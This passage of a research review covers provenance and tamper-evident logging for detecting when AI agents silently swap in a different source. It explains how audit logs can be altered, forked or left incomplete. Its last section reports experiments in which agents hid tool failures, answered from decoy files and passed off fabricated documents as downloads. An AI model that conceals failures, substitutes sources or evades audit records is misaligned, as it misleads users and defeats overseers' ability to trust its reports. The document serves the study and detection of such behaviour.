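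The result of this query depends on how the recorder treats the failed call. Since call 1 targeted the presentation, a programmer might reasonably have the recorder write `used(ex:call1, ex:presentation)`. The call produced an error message, which went into the model's context before the model produced the answer. The search would follow this path from the answer back to the presentation, and the run would pass. The record above avoids this by storing the failed call's target as an attribute and writing a `used` line only when a call has read something.

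A different query is needed when the agent has made the "source" itself, as in the run where GPT-5 wrote a report on the Arab Spring and saved it under the requested file name. This query checks, for each file the agent read, whether an earlier activity in the same run generated it. If the agent fabricated `Q4_report_FINAL.pptx` and then read it back, the file would have a `wasGeneratedBy` line pointing to one of the run's activities, which a file that existed before the run would lack.

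Some of the files this query finds will be legitimate. For example, an agent may convert a presentation to plain text, save the text and read it back. The checker should therefore trace each file back to its source. The converted text traces back through the conversion program to the presentation, while the made-up report traces back only to the model and whatever was in its context.

Both queries need a separate entity for each version of a file. If the recorder identified files by name alone, the user's presentation and the agent's replacement would be the same entity, and the ancestry query would wrongly trace the answer to the requested source. The recorder also has to detect the write. If the agent creates the file with a shell command and the recorder stores only the text of the command, the record may have no `wasGeneratedBy` line for the file.

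PROV also has more specific kinds of derivation, including *revision*, for a revised version of an original, and *quotation*, for a copy of some or all of it. If a revision link connected a December draft to the final slides, a checker could recognise the draft as another version of the requested source rather than an unrelated file. But somebody has to add these links, and folders of office documents rarely contain them.

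### PROV-AGENT

An ordinary PROV record treats `ex:answering` as a single activity, with no standard place for the prompt, the model's name or its settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds these, with the aim of recording agents in the same graph as the simulations and instruments around them. Some agent software already recorded prompts and responses, but usually in isolation from the rest of the workflow, so nobody could trace how a bad decision affected later results.

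PROV-AGENT defines an *AIAgent* as a type of PROV agent. It records each tool run as an *AgentTool* activity and each model call as an *AIModelInvocation* activity. A model invocation uses a *Prompt* and an *AIModel*, which stores the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The invocation generates *ResponseData*, which the record attributes to the agent. If a tool relied on a model's response, a `wasInformedBy` link connects the tool's activity to the model invocation. Ordinary tasks, scientific data, measurements of processor use, and details of where a task ran each have their own class.

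The recorder is an extension of Flowcept, an open-source system that collects provenance from many machines while a workflow runs and merges it in one database. The developer attaches it in two places:

- **Tools.** When an MCP server starts, Flowcept creates a record for the agent. The developer then adds the line `@flowcept_agent_tool` above the code of each tool. This is a decorator, a Python feature that wraps a function in extra behaviour. Whenever the tool runs, the wrapper saves its inputs and outputs and links them to the agent.
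- **Models.** The developer passes the model object through a wrapper called `FlowceptLLM`. It saves each prompt and response, the details of the model and, optionally, the response time.

The recording therefore does not depend on the model, but the developer has to add the decorator to each tool and call each model through the wrapper. Any tool or model call that the developer missed would leave no such entry.

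Souza and colleagues' example also differs from a typical office assistant because the model call happens inside the tool, a function that builds a prompt, calls a model and returns a decision. In the invented run, the file reader returns text that goes into the prompt of a later model call. PROV-AGENT can represent this because it saves the prompt, and a checker could search that prompt for the text of the notes. But the wrapper would have to cover the model that chooses the tools as well as any model that a tool calls.

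The evaluation is based on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each layer, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of different control settings for upcoming layers. Another program scores the options. A tool then sends the scores and other information, such as earlier decisions, to GPT-4o in the cloud, which chooses an option. The choice for one layer therefore feeds into the choice for the next, and an early mistake could affect the rest of the print, which may have thousands of layers.

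Souza and colleagues show how the graph can answer five queries:

1. Which inputs, back to the original sensor data, led to a decision?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, what were the options, and what was its reasoning?
3. What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision affect later activities?
5. Where did faulty data come from, and where did it spread?

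The first of these is the ancestry query from the invented run on a larger scale, and it works across the printer, the supercomputer and the cloud. The second retrieves the text of the model's response, which may contain a stated reason, but the record can't establish that this reason produced the decision. The fifth would be useful after somebody discovers a substitution, because it traces the wrong figure forward into everything that used it.

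The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary. The queries ran on a workflow that mimics the planned one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The evaluation gives no figures for how much the recorder slowed the work, how many events it missed or how often the queries gave correct answers. It also did not test whether a query would find a deliberately substituted source. The demonstration does establish that tool calls, model calls and ordinary tasks fit in one PROV graph, and that someone can trace a decision back through it to the original data.

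### Influence and support

A path from a source to an answer shows that the source could have influenced the answer, but not that the source justifies it. Wang and colleagues build their survey around this distinction. They represent a run as an execution graph whose nodes are either content, such as documents and claims, or events, such as tool calls. Nine types of relation connect the nodes, and the evidence needed to establish a relation depends on its type.

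| Relation | How to establish it | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate | read the runtime's log | the answering step received the text of the notes |
| Update | read the log, if the store keeps versions | none |
| Trigger | rerun without the cause, unless the runtime itself launched the step | the error led the agent to list the folder |
| Depend-on | rerun with an input removed or changed | the read call took its file name from the listing |
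| Derive | compare the contents | "48.2 million" repeats a figure in the notes |
| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | judge the contents | the notes contradict slide 3 |

PROV's Influence relation covers Trigger and Depend-on. The error message influenced the answer, because the agent would probably never have opened the notes without it, but it is not evidence about revenue. Conversely, a document can support a claim even if no agent ever opened it. PROV has no counterpart to Support and Contradict because it records how things came about and does not compare their contents.

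Wang and colleagues project the execution graph *G* onto an evidence view, π(*G*). The projection keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links and drops the other five kinds. It then adds a *support-candidate* link from an item to a claim if content could have flowed that way through at least one recorded step and no Support or Invalidate link connects them. A candidate link means only that someone should check whether the item supports the claim. Applying the projection again changes nothing (π(π(*G*)) = π(*G*)). In their worked example, the projection keeps 7 of 20 links and adds 4 candidates.

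The projection loses information, so different runs can have the same evidence view, which can hide a substitution. Wang and colleagues define a citation error as a case where a judge finds that the source an agent cited for a claim does not support it. The invented run contains one because the presentation gives 46.9 million, not 48.2 million. If the notes had also said 46.9 million, the presentation would support the answer even though the agent never opened it, and there would be no citation error. Only the execution graph would show the substitution, because it contains no successful read of the presentation.

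Wang and colleagues argue that more detailed logging cannot establish the Depend-on and Support relations. Depend-on requires reruns or some other way of following influence, and Support requires a judgment with an agreed threshold. They would therefore keep logging at the level of individual steps and use the remaining resources to establish these two relations. The Use and Generate links, which a runtime can log, are enough to detect basic substitution, where the agent never read the requested source. When the agent opened two files and took the figure from the wrong one, a checker has to establish Depend-on, which takes one rerun for each link in doubt.

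### Three gaps in the research

The survey covers 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. Wang and colleagues identify three gaps.

Few of the reviewed systems record detailed provenance and put it to several uses. Those that check citations mostly cover retrieved passages and final answers, not tools or memory. Those that enforce security rules track data into tool calls, but often don't check whether the evidence supports the agent's claims. Detecting a substitution requires parts of both approaches, because the checker has to know what the agent opened and what it later claimed.

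None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory to the final answer. The benchmarks that supply correct answers for provenance relations label only one kind of relation each, such as whether a source supports a claim. Developers can therefore measure parts of a lineage system but have no standard test for the whole system.

They also found little reporting of traces with protection against alteration.

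Wang and colleagues' survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions, so it would miss any system outside that network. They rated coverage jointly, with no independent second rater. The finding about combined uses rests on a table that lists only each system's main purpose, so they describe the combination as limited rather than absent.

They observe that completeness is hard to test because measuring how much of a run was recorded requires knowing what the record is missing. They suggest running the agent under a reference system that logs everything and comparing the ordinary record with that log. Accuracy is also hard to test because people can reasonably disagree about which inputs a step depended on, so there may be no single correct graph.

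### Reconstructing missing links from a log

Most agents don't run under anything like PROV-AGENT. They leave a chronological log, in which neighbouring calls may be unrelated and a late call may reuse a file from much earlier. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) try to recover the dependencies between calls afterwards, without changing the agent's software.

Their system begins with exact matches. From each tool's output it extracts identifying strings, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. If the arguments of a later call contain one of these strings, it adds a link from the earlier output to the later call. In symbols, the output *e*<sub>j</sub> leads to the call *a*<sub>i</sub> if

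*K*(*e*<sub>j</sub>) ∩ refs(*c*<sub>i</sub>.args) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*,

where *K* is the set of identifying strings for that output and refs(*c*<sub>i</sub>.args) is the set of references in the later call's arguments. The condition on *j* and *i* prevents a call from depending on something that came after it.

The system also looks for looser connections, such as a number or search term that appears in one output and again in a later argument, and stores these as candidates. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph. The system accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and follows the graph's format. These checks can reject impossible links but not plausible false ones, so it helps that exact links, candidates and the model's edits remain distinguishable in the result.

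In the invented run, the exact rule would correctly connect the folder listing to the read call, because `Q4_notes.txt` appears in both the listing and the call's arguments. It would not connect the notes to the final report, because it links outputs only to later tool calls and the report is not a tool call. A checker could match "48.2" in the notes and the report, but that link would only be inferred.

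The evidence that this works is still limited. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct dependencies by hand in 10 traces and call the early results promising, with a full evaluation under way. In one of the two uses they describe, a physics task about a hypothetical hydrogen atom, the graph showed how several quantities fed into one constant, which then fed into two energy calculations and the final frequency. The log contained all these steps but not the connections between them.

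The other use is comparing runs, which was also a question in the first Provenance Challenge. AgentTrails groups similar tool calls from several runs of the same task and merges the runs into one graph, which makes it easy to tell steps that many runs share from steps that appear in only one. In a gene-analysis task, the lower-scoring runs contained extra calls away from the main path. An organisation that asks an agent for the same figure every quarter could use such a graph to notice the one run that read a text file instead of the slides. If every run had made the same substitution, though, it would look like a normal step in the graph.

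## Tamper-evident records and determined concealment

A query over a lineage record gives the right answer only if the record is sound. A sound record has four separate properties, and an ordinary log may have none of them.

| Property | What it means in the invented run | What helps to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | nobody has changed the entry for call 3 since the recorder wrote it | hashes, with a copy held elsewhere |
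| Origin | the entry comes from the runtime and not from an impostor | a digital signature |
| Completeness | the agent opened no file that is missing from the record | a second record that somebody else writes |
| Truth | call 3 really returned the text in the entry, and that text is accurate | comparison with other evidence |

Integrity and origin are the easier two, because hashes and signatures are mature technology.

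### Secure provenance before AI agents

Work on these properties predates AI agents. Hasan, Sion and Winslett, in *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (2009), designed a provenance chain that travels with a document as people edit it and pass it on. They assume that users fully control their own computers and may want to rewrite history. Each editor's entry contains the editor's identity, a description of the changes and a hash of the resulting document. The editor then signs a checksum that also covers the previous editor's checksum:

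*C*<sub>i</sub> = *S*<sub>i</sub>(hash(entry<sub>i</sub>) | *C*<sub>i−1</sub>),

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the signature of editor *i* and the bar joins two strings.

An editor acting alone can't remove other people's entries from the start or middle of the chain, or insert new ones there, without the next audit exposing it. One example from Hasan and colleagues is a farmer who wants to delete the record that a sick cow once lived on his feed lot. The end of the chain is weaker because whoever holds the document last can remove recent entries with the help of an earlier editor. Hasan and colleagues conclude that technical means alone can't prevent this.

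Hasan and colleagues deliberately tracked only writes. If someone changes a document without adding an entry, the document no longer matches the last hash in the chain, so the change can be detected. Reading a file leaves no such trace. People can also read through unmonitored channels and reproduce the text later, so the researchers called tracking reads "impractical and necessarily insecure". A later journal version, *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance* (2009), also recorded reads, with a modest slowdown, but reads through unmonitored channels still go unrecorded.

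Source substitution concerns what an agent reads, so the objection applies directly. But it is weaker for an agent than for a person, because the runtime assembles everything the model sees, apart from what it learned in training, and can record all of it. The objection applies fully if the person who wants to hide a read also controls the runtime.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash chain makes each entry depend on the one before it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a simple version. The recorder joins an entry's content to the previous entry's hash and applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. For the invented run, the chain could look like this, with short made-up values in place of real hashes:

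| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open `Q4_report_FINAL.pptx`; error | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | list folder; two files found | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | read `Q4_notes.txt`; text returned | b05a | 2f94 |

If somebody later changes "error" in entry 1 to "ok", so that the agent seems to have read the presentation, a verifier who recomputes the entry's hash gets e3d8 instead of the logged 7c1e. If the editor also replaces the stored 7c1e with e3d8, the mismatch moves to entry 2, which still lists 7c1e as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 is also detectable, because entry 3 refers to a hash, b05a, that no remaining entry has.

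Verifying the chain doesn't expose every change. Deleting entry 3, the read of the notes, leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. Someone who controls the whole log can also edit an entry and recompute every hash so that the entries fit together again. In both cases the chain no longer ends in 2f94, so anyone who kept a copy of that value can see that the log has changed. A copy kept where the log's owner can't alter it is called an anchor.

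### Merkle trees and anchors

Anchoring every entry separately would be expensive, so recorders usually anchor entries in batches. A Merkle tree reduces a whole batch to one hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use batches of 100 in most of their tests, but three entries are enough to show how it works. The recorder hashes each entry to get L1, L2 and L3. It then repeats L3, because the tree needs two, four, eight or some other power of two. It hashes these values in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

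*M* = H(H(L1, L2), H(L3, L3)).

The result *M* is called the Merkle root, and changing any entry changes it. To prove that the entry for the read of the notes is in the batch, the operator discloses the entry and the value H(L1, L2). An auditor hashes the entry to get L3, computes H(L3, L3), combines it with the disclosed value and compares the result with *M*. The auditor does not need to see the other two entries. In a batch of 100, a proof needs only seven hashes.

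The Flight Recorder also chains the batches. The value for batch *t* is

*R*<sub>t</sub> = H(*M*<sub>t</sub> ‖ *R*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where ‖ joins two strings, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The recorder publishes *R*<sub>t</sub> and a pointer to the previous value on a public blockchain, which acts as the anchor. None of the log's content goes there.

An operator could instead anchor the record by sending the value to a timestamping authority or to a transparency log, a public list that only allows additions. Everyone relying on the record then has to trust whoever runs that service. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worth using mainly when organisations are in dispute and had not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

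Each layer was tested by tampering with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry. Adding the Merkle tree caught these as well. Neither layer caught any of the ten forks, which are alternative histories whose hashes are all consistent, but comparison with the anchor exposed them all. An operator who rewrites a log and recomputes its hashes creates something very like a fork, so a chain without an anchor gives little protection against a determined operator.

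An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the operator published it. More frequent anchoring shortens the period in which someone could rewrite recent entries unnoticed.

### Agent Flight Recorder: trusting the recorder

The Flight Recorder intercepts tool calls on the operator's side. For each action, it stores what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved it, what actually ran and what came back, including errors. It also stores hashes of the sources the agent retrieved, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid logging it. For the invented run, the record would include both the failed attempt to open the presentation and the hash of the notes.

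The full content of each event sits in a separate encrypted store. Each event has its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This depends on the operator cooperating and keeping the data. If the store disappears, the anchor still proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover its content.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not a goal. The recorder protects the events it receives, and others have to trust the operator to send it every call. The researchers also accept that, as Schneier and Kelsey described in 1999, nobody can rely on entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, since these can be false even if the record is intact.

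### Notarized Agents: trusting the service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, moves the job of recording to the other end of the call. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it, using a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. The protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The token's issuer has signed it, so nobody can substitute another key.
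2. The service carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

A dishonest operator can't forge such a receipt without stealing a service's key. Even a stolen key does limited damage, because the owner rejects receipts that entered the log after the key was revoked. The owner relies on the log's clock, since a thief could put any date on the receipt itself.

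If the folder in the invented example were on a cloud storage service that used Sello, the owner would find a receipt for `Q4_notes.txt` and could confirm which file it referred to by hashing a copy. But there might also be a successful receipt for the presentation, because the service may have delivered the file before the agent's reader failed to parse it. The receipt would only show what the service sent, so a checker would still need the runtime's error entry to find out that the agent couldn't read the file. If the folder were on the user's own computer, there would be no outside service to sign receipts.

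Figuera suggests comparing an agent's own account with the receipts and treating any disagreement as a warning sign. No services issue Sello receipts yet, so this is still only a proposal. Services have little reason to issue them, and Figuera expects this to change only if regulators require receipts, payment systems depend on them or customers pay for them.

### Warrant Certificate Authorities: trusting the source

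A receipt can show that a service returned some text without showing whether the service is reputable. Bondar (2026), in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, proposes certificates for data sources, modelled on those that websites use to prove their identity. An authority would audit an organisation, such as a drug regulator or a weather service, and certify its signing key for a particular field. The authority would not judge individual answers, because Bondar argues that certifying content requires judgments that don't scale and would lead people to trust the "certified" label more than it deserves.

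The certified source signs a hash of the query, the response, the time, the agent's identity and a random number that the agent supplied:

signature = Sign(H(query ‖ response ‖ time ‖ random number ‖ agent)).

The signature ties the response to the query, so someone who intercepts the response can't attach it to another query. The random number prevents them from presenting an old response as a new one. An intermediary called the provenance layer checks the signature, adds the exchange to a hash-chained log and passes the response to the agent.

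Bondar defines four levels of adoption. Level 0 has no provenance, and level 1 logs which source answered. Level 2 requires signatures from certified sources. At level 3, every external request must go through the provenance layer, and the agent can't connect to sources directly. The layer also keeps rejected data out of the agent's context, so this design could prevent some substitutions. If only the company's official reporting system had a certificate, the agent would never receive text from an uncertified notes folder. But if one certified storage service held both files, responses containing either would carry valid signatures, and a checker would have to look at the file name in the signed query to tell them apart.

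The draft also considers agents that write their own sources. An agent with permission to write to a certified source could save text there and read it back with a valid signature. When Bondar checked a formal model of the system by computer, this happened within three steps if agents had write access, and in none of the 286 states explored if they didn't. The draft proposes giving agents read-only access, giving no credit to text that the same agent wrote, or requiring an institutional review before anyone can query the new text. In the run where GPT-5 fabricated its own report on the Arab Spring, it also wrote text and read it back, but used an ordinary file instead of a certified source.

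Bondar's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, which develops internet standards. It was set to expire on 2 September 2026. The proposal would also require sources to change their software, which most publishers have no immediate reason to do.

### Notarised web sessions

Outside evidence can come even from a website that doesn't support any of these schemes. Web connections normally use TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https". The visitor's computer and the server share the session's encryption keys, so the visitor could make up a transcript, and a saved one therefore proves nothing to others. A notary solves this by taking part in the connection.

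*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check agents that run on somebody else's computers. The agent's host and the notary jointly carry out the encrypted connection, and neither can complete it alone. Only the host sees the text. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a value that fixes the content without revealing it. The host can later disclose selected parts to a verifier while keeping passwords hidden. The verifier has to trust the notary and the website, but not the host.

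Grigor and colleagues apply the method to model calls as well as tool calls. This helps detect substitution because a request to a hosted model usually contains the whole conversation, including earlier tool results. In the invented run, a notarised request would show that the model received the text of the notes before it answered "48.2 million". If the tool call also has a proof, the verifier can check that the tool's output matches the text in the model's next request. Notarising the model call alone would not reveal whether the host had altered the tool's result before sending it to the model.

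An alternative is a proxy inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The proxy is faster but handles the unencrypted text, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data. In their example of a trading agent, the proxy authenticates market prices and the notary authenticates the model's decisions.

Both methods are harder to use when a commercial router sits between an agent and its tools. *TrustedARI* (2026), a proposal for securing such routers, notes that existing notary methods may expose the plain text to the router, be unable to build some of the queries it needs, or require resource-intensive proofs over the whole exchange.

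### What each party could misstate

| Party | What it could misstate | Outside record that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | which source its answer rests on, or which steps it carried out | the runtime's record of tool calls |
| Runtime | whether a call happened or succeeded, or what text came back | a receipt from the tool server, or the log of a gateway that every call must pass |
| Operator | what the log used to contain, or which software was running | an earlier anchor; receipts and notarised sessions; proof from the hardware of which code ran |
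| Tool server | what the publisher sent it, or what it gave the agent | the publisher's signature on the content; the runtime's log |
| Publisher | the facts, or which version of a page it served | an independent source; a copy or hash that somebody saved earlier |

The top row covers careless substitution, and the other rows matter when someone has a reason to tamper. An outside record helps only if its keeper is independent of the suspected party. If one company runs an office's runtime, file reader and shared folder, the three middle rows describe the same party, and their records are not independent checks on one another.

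### Events that never reach the recorder

The main weakness of tamper-evident records is that they can be incomplete, and stronger cryptography does not fix that. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing possible histories that leave identical records. In the case of source substitution, an agent might read only the presentation in one history, and in another also read the notes but omit that read from its log. The two logs are identical, including every signature, hash and anchor. Any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both, so it cannot confirm that the agent used only the presentation.

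The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The negative result still holds if the party can also invent entries, because that would make it harder to check. A record that differs between the two histories would help, but someone outside the audited party has to write it.

Zhao constructs a case in which a firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log verifies correctly and lists three external e-mails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. The mismatch doesn't prove that the agent concealed anything, because a person might have sent the fourth e-mail from the same account, so Zhao's verdict on that e-mail is "undecidable". Zhao also cites a recent test in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged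 all 28.

An incomplete record can also make an honest agent look dishonest. The basic test for substitution is whether a read is missing from the log, so if the agent had read the presentation through a tool that the recorder didn't cover, a faithful answer would look like a substitution. Under Zhao's rules, a missing entry counts as a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant period.

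The most direct remedy is to make the recorder the only route to outside data, as level 3 of Bondar's draft requires and as Liu and colleagues tried to do in their tests. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove it is running an unmodified, published version of the software. An outsider could then check the gateway's code without trusting the operator. Stolen hardware keys and channels outside the protected area would remain risks, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work.

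Operators can also compare the agent's log with a second record. An action found only in the second record suggests an omission, and one found only in the agent's log suggests a fabrication. Both records need enough detail for this to work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in the log from whether the log keeps enough fields to reconstruct it. An entry that shows a successful file read without the file's name would record the action but couldn't reveal a substitution.

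More complete records increase the risk to privacy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a full log may contain personal data, the whole task and access credentials, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed for the check. For source substitution, a document identifier, a content hash, the outcome and the time would often be enough.

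### A recorder run by someone with a motive

If the agent is the only party that might conceal something, a fairly simple remedy is for the operator to run the recorder as a separate program and keep its storage and signing keys out of the agent's reach. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by agent systems.

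A dishonest operator is much harder to deal with because it controls both the software and the log. Anchors limit later rewriting, and receipts and notarised sessions provide evidence that the operator can't forge alone, though it may still withhold some of that evidence. Grigor and colleagues say that their system proves an output genuine but doesn't stop a host from running an agent repeatedly and showing only the result it prefers. The system also doesn't yet guarantee that a proof is recent, so an old answer could pass as a new one. They propose trusted timestamps or public random values to fix this. Registering each request with an outside party before the run would make a missing result noticeable.

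Public logs have a similar problem. Figuera observes that a log could return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The owner could download the whole log, send receipts to several independent logs, or require the log to sign a statement that its search results are complete. None of these helps if the agent never contacted a service that issues receipts. Figuera tentatively suggests having certain services send the owner regular signals during a session, so that missing signals would be suspicious, but an operator might be able to block the signals too.

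Anchoring has to be regular for the same reason. An operator who delays it gains time to change recent entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an outside party watch for gaps. A public anchor deters very little if nobody checks it.

Receipts are also vulnerable to collusion, since an operator and a service can agree to produce a false receipt with a valid signature. When an action involves several independent services, all of them would have to collude to support a false account, and a missing receipt from one would raise suspicion. Reading a file usually involves only one service, so source substitution is harder to check this way than a purchase that also passes through a bank and a delivery company.

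### Sources that serve false or changed content

None of these designs establishes that a source is correct. Bondar places wrong data from a certified source outside the draft's scope, and Grigor and colleagues assume that websites and model providers behave as specified. If the presentation contained the wrong revenue figure, an agent that repeated it would not have substituted a source. The lineage record would correctly trace the figure to the presentation, and someone would need another source, such as the company's accounts, to find the error.

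Substitution is harder to detect when the source changes. A publisher may correct a page after the agent reads it, or serve different text to different visitors. A checker who opens the page later could then wrongly accuse the agent of using another source, or fail to notice that it did. A content hash taken during the run shows whether the later page is identical, but nobody can recover the earlier text from the hash. The recorder therefore has to keep the text or a reference to a copy in a reliable archive. Publishers could help by signing numbered versions of their documents, which would let a checker tell a revised report from an unrelated one.

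A notary's signature confirms only what the server sent, so a signed transcript may contain a block page instead of the requested article. The checker still has to open the saved copy and see whether it is the document the user asked for.

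## Experiments on how often agents substitute sources

The value of a lineage record depends partly on how often agents substitute sources without saying so. To study this, researchers break an agent's tools or block the document it needs, then check whether the agent discloses the problem in its final report. The most direct evidence comes from the December 2025 experiment by Guo and colleagues, which produced several of the cases described earlier. Later experiments tested newer models, but on different tasks.

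### The decoy-file task

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in eight fields, including medicine, law and economics, and gave them to agents built on 11 models. In every task, the agent needed a document that it could not open, could not download or could not answer from. The tasks were of five types, and the published percentages imply 40 of each.

| What went wrong | What counted as concealment | Average | Range across models |
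|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader failed | no mention of the failure or of another source | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file opened but did not contain the answer | a definite answer with no mention of the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file would not open, and a readable decoy was in the same folder | an answer from the decoy, with no disclosure | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no download tool | no mention that the download failed | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
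| The document to download did not exist | no mention that the download failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

The third row describes the situation in the invented example. The researchers stated in the request that the named file contained all the necessary information, and they removed any wording that explicitly pressured the agent.

They define upward deception by comparing success judged from the report with success judged from the trace. In the decoy task, the agent can't open the file and so can't have done what the user asked, which means only the report needs judging. GPT-5 first classified whether the agent had admitted a failure, disclosed its source or simply given an answer, and then compared the answer with the decoy's text. A run counted as an undisclosed substitution only if the agent admitted no failure, disclosed no source and gave an answer that came from the decoy.

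GLM-4.5 had the highest rate, at 90%. Six other models were between 55% and 72.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 42.5%, GPT-4.1 at 40% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 35%. Llama 3.1 405B was far below the rest at 2.5%. With 40 tasks per model, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the differences in the middle of the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Despite its low rate on the decoy measure, Llama hid the failure in 35% of tasks where the file reader was broken and in 97.5% of those where it had no download tool. The measure counts only failures hidden by taking a number from the decoy, so it misses cases where an agent invents one.

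### Fabricated files

In the two download tasks, the agent had to find a document online, save it under a given name and usually do a second task with it. Some agents wrote a document and presented it as the download. On average, agents did this in 22% of tasks where the download tool was missing and 45% of tasks where the document did not exist. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus did it in 70% of the tasks with a nonexistent document. These figures are conservative because Guo and colleagues counted a run as honest if either the report or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic.

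GPT-5 had fabrication rates of 5% and 0%. It often created a file too, but consistently labelled it as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had tested its models with sabotaged tools and impossible instructions, and had trained GPT-5 specifically against deception. Yet GPT-5 used the decoy without disclosure in 42.5% of tasks, so whatever kept it from passing off invented files did not prevent undisclosed switching between real ones.

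### How the request affects the rate

Guo and colleagues then changed the requests for three models that had shown a lot of concealment. The percentages below are from before and after each change.

| Change | Measure | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | failure concealed | 87.5 → 47.5 | 95.0 → 72.5 | 87.5 → 52.5 |
| Remove the second task | failure concealed | 90.0 → 70.0 | 90.0 → 76.3 | 62.5 → 60.0 |
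| Remove the second task | file fabricated | 52.5 → 52.5 | 51.3 → 56.3 | 40.0 → 46.3 |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | concealment | 63.8 → 25.0 | 83.3 → 50.0 | 77.5 → 30.0 |

The answer format matters because an agent that must choose one option from a list has nowhere to write that it couldn't open the file. Companies often impose such formats so that another program can read the answer. Adding a separate field for problems would let the agent disclose them while keeping the answer readable by the program.

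Removing the second task made agents somewhat more likely to admit that a download had failed, but no less likely to fabricate the file. Removing hints about the document's contents had little effect on either behavior.

The honesty instruction had the largest effect overall, though it left between a quarter and a half of the runs deceptive. The paper describes adding it only to the tasks with a broken reader or an irrelevant file, but the starting figures for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 equal their averages over those two tasks and the decoy task, so the results probably include decoy runs. The paper gives no separate figure for how much the instruction reduced substitution.

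### Results for 2026 models

The closest 2026 counterpart to the decoy task is AgentHeal, the benchmark of blocked web pages. Its test environment contains 161 invented websites. Liu and colleagues gave each version of a document a different value for the answer, so the number an agent reports identifies the version it used. The search engine mostly returns look-alikes, and reaching a legitimate copy takes an average of 4.2 steps through places such as web archives.

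When no legitimate copy or other version was available, agents correctly gave no answer and named the obstacle in 58% of cases on average across 13 models. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 88% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 78%, but MiniMax-3.1-Flash did so in only 19%. The report form had a field for listing substitutions, so agents did not fail for lack of a place to disclose them.

The remaining 42% includes runs in which the agent invented a value, broke a site's access rules or ran out of steps, as well as substitutions, so it is not a substitution rate. Liu and colleagues label undisclosed use of another version and adoption of a look-alike as separate outcomes, but report no separate rate for either. Their blocked resources include datasets, which makes the benchmark relevant to research agents, but they don't report results for datasets separately from those for articles and web pages.

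More capable models were not always more honest. Qwen3.8-27B recovered the right information in 45.8% of the tasks where this was possible, compared with 11.1% for the smaller and older Qwen3-8B. But when no legitimate copy existed, it reported this honestly in only 54.2% of cases, while the smaller model did so in 61.8%. An agent that is better at finding alternatives may also find more unsuitable ones. As in the 2025 experiment, instructions helped. A prompt with access rules and a reporting checklist raised honest reporting by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 68.4% to 82.7%.

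*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) tested nine models on pairs of tasks. The neutral version of each task contained only ordinary requirements, and the induced version added pressure, an incentive, a gap in oversight or a conflict between goals. One group of tasks involved tool use, including tools that returned explicit errors. Agents misrepresented what had happened in 2.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 23.8% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of neutral cases and in 27% to 81% of induced cases.

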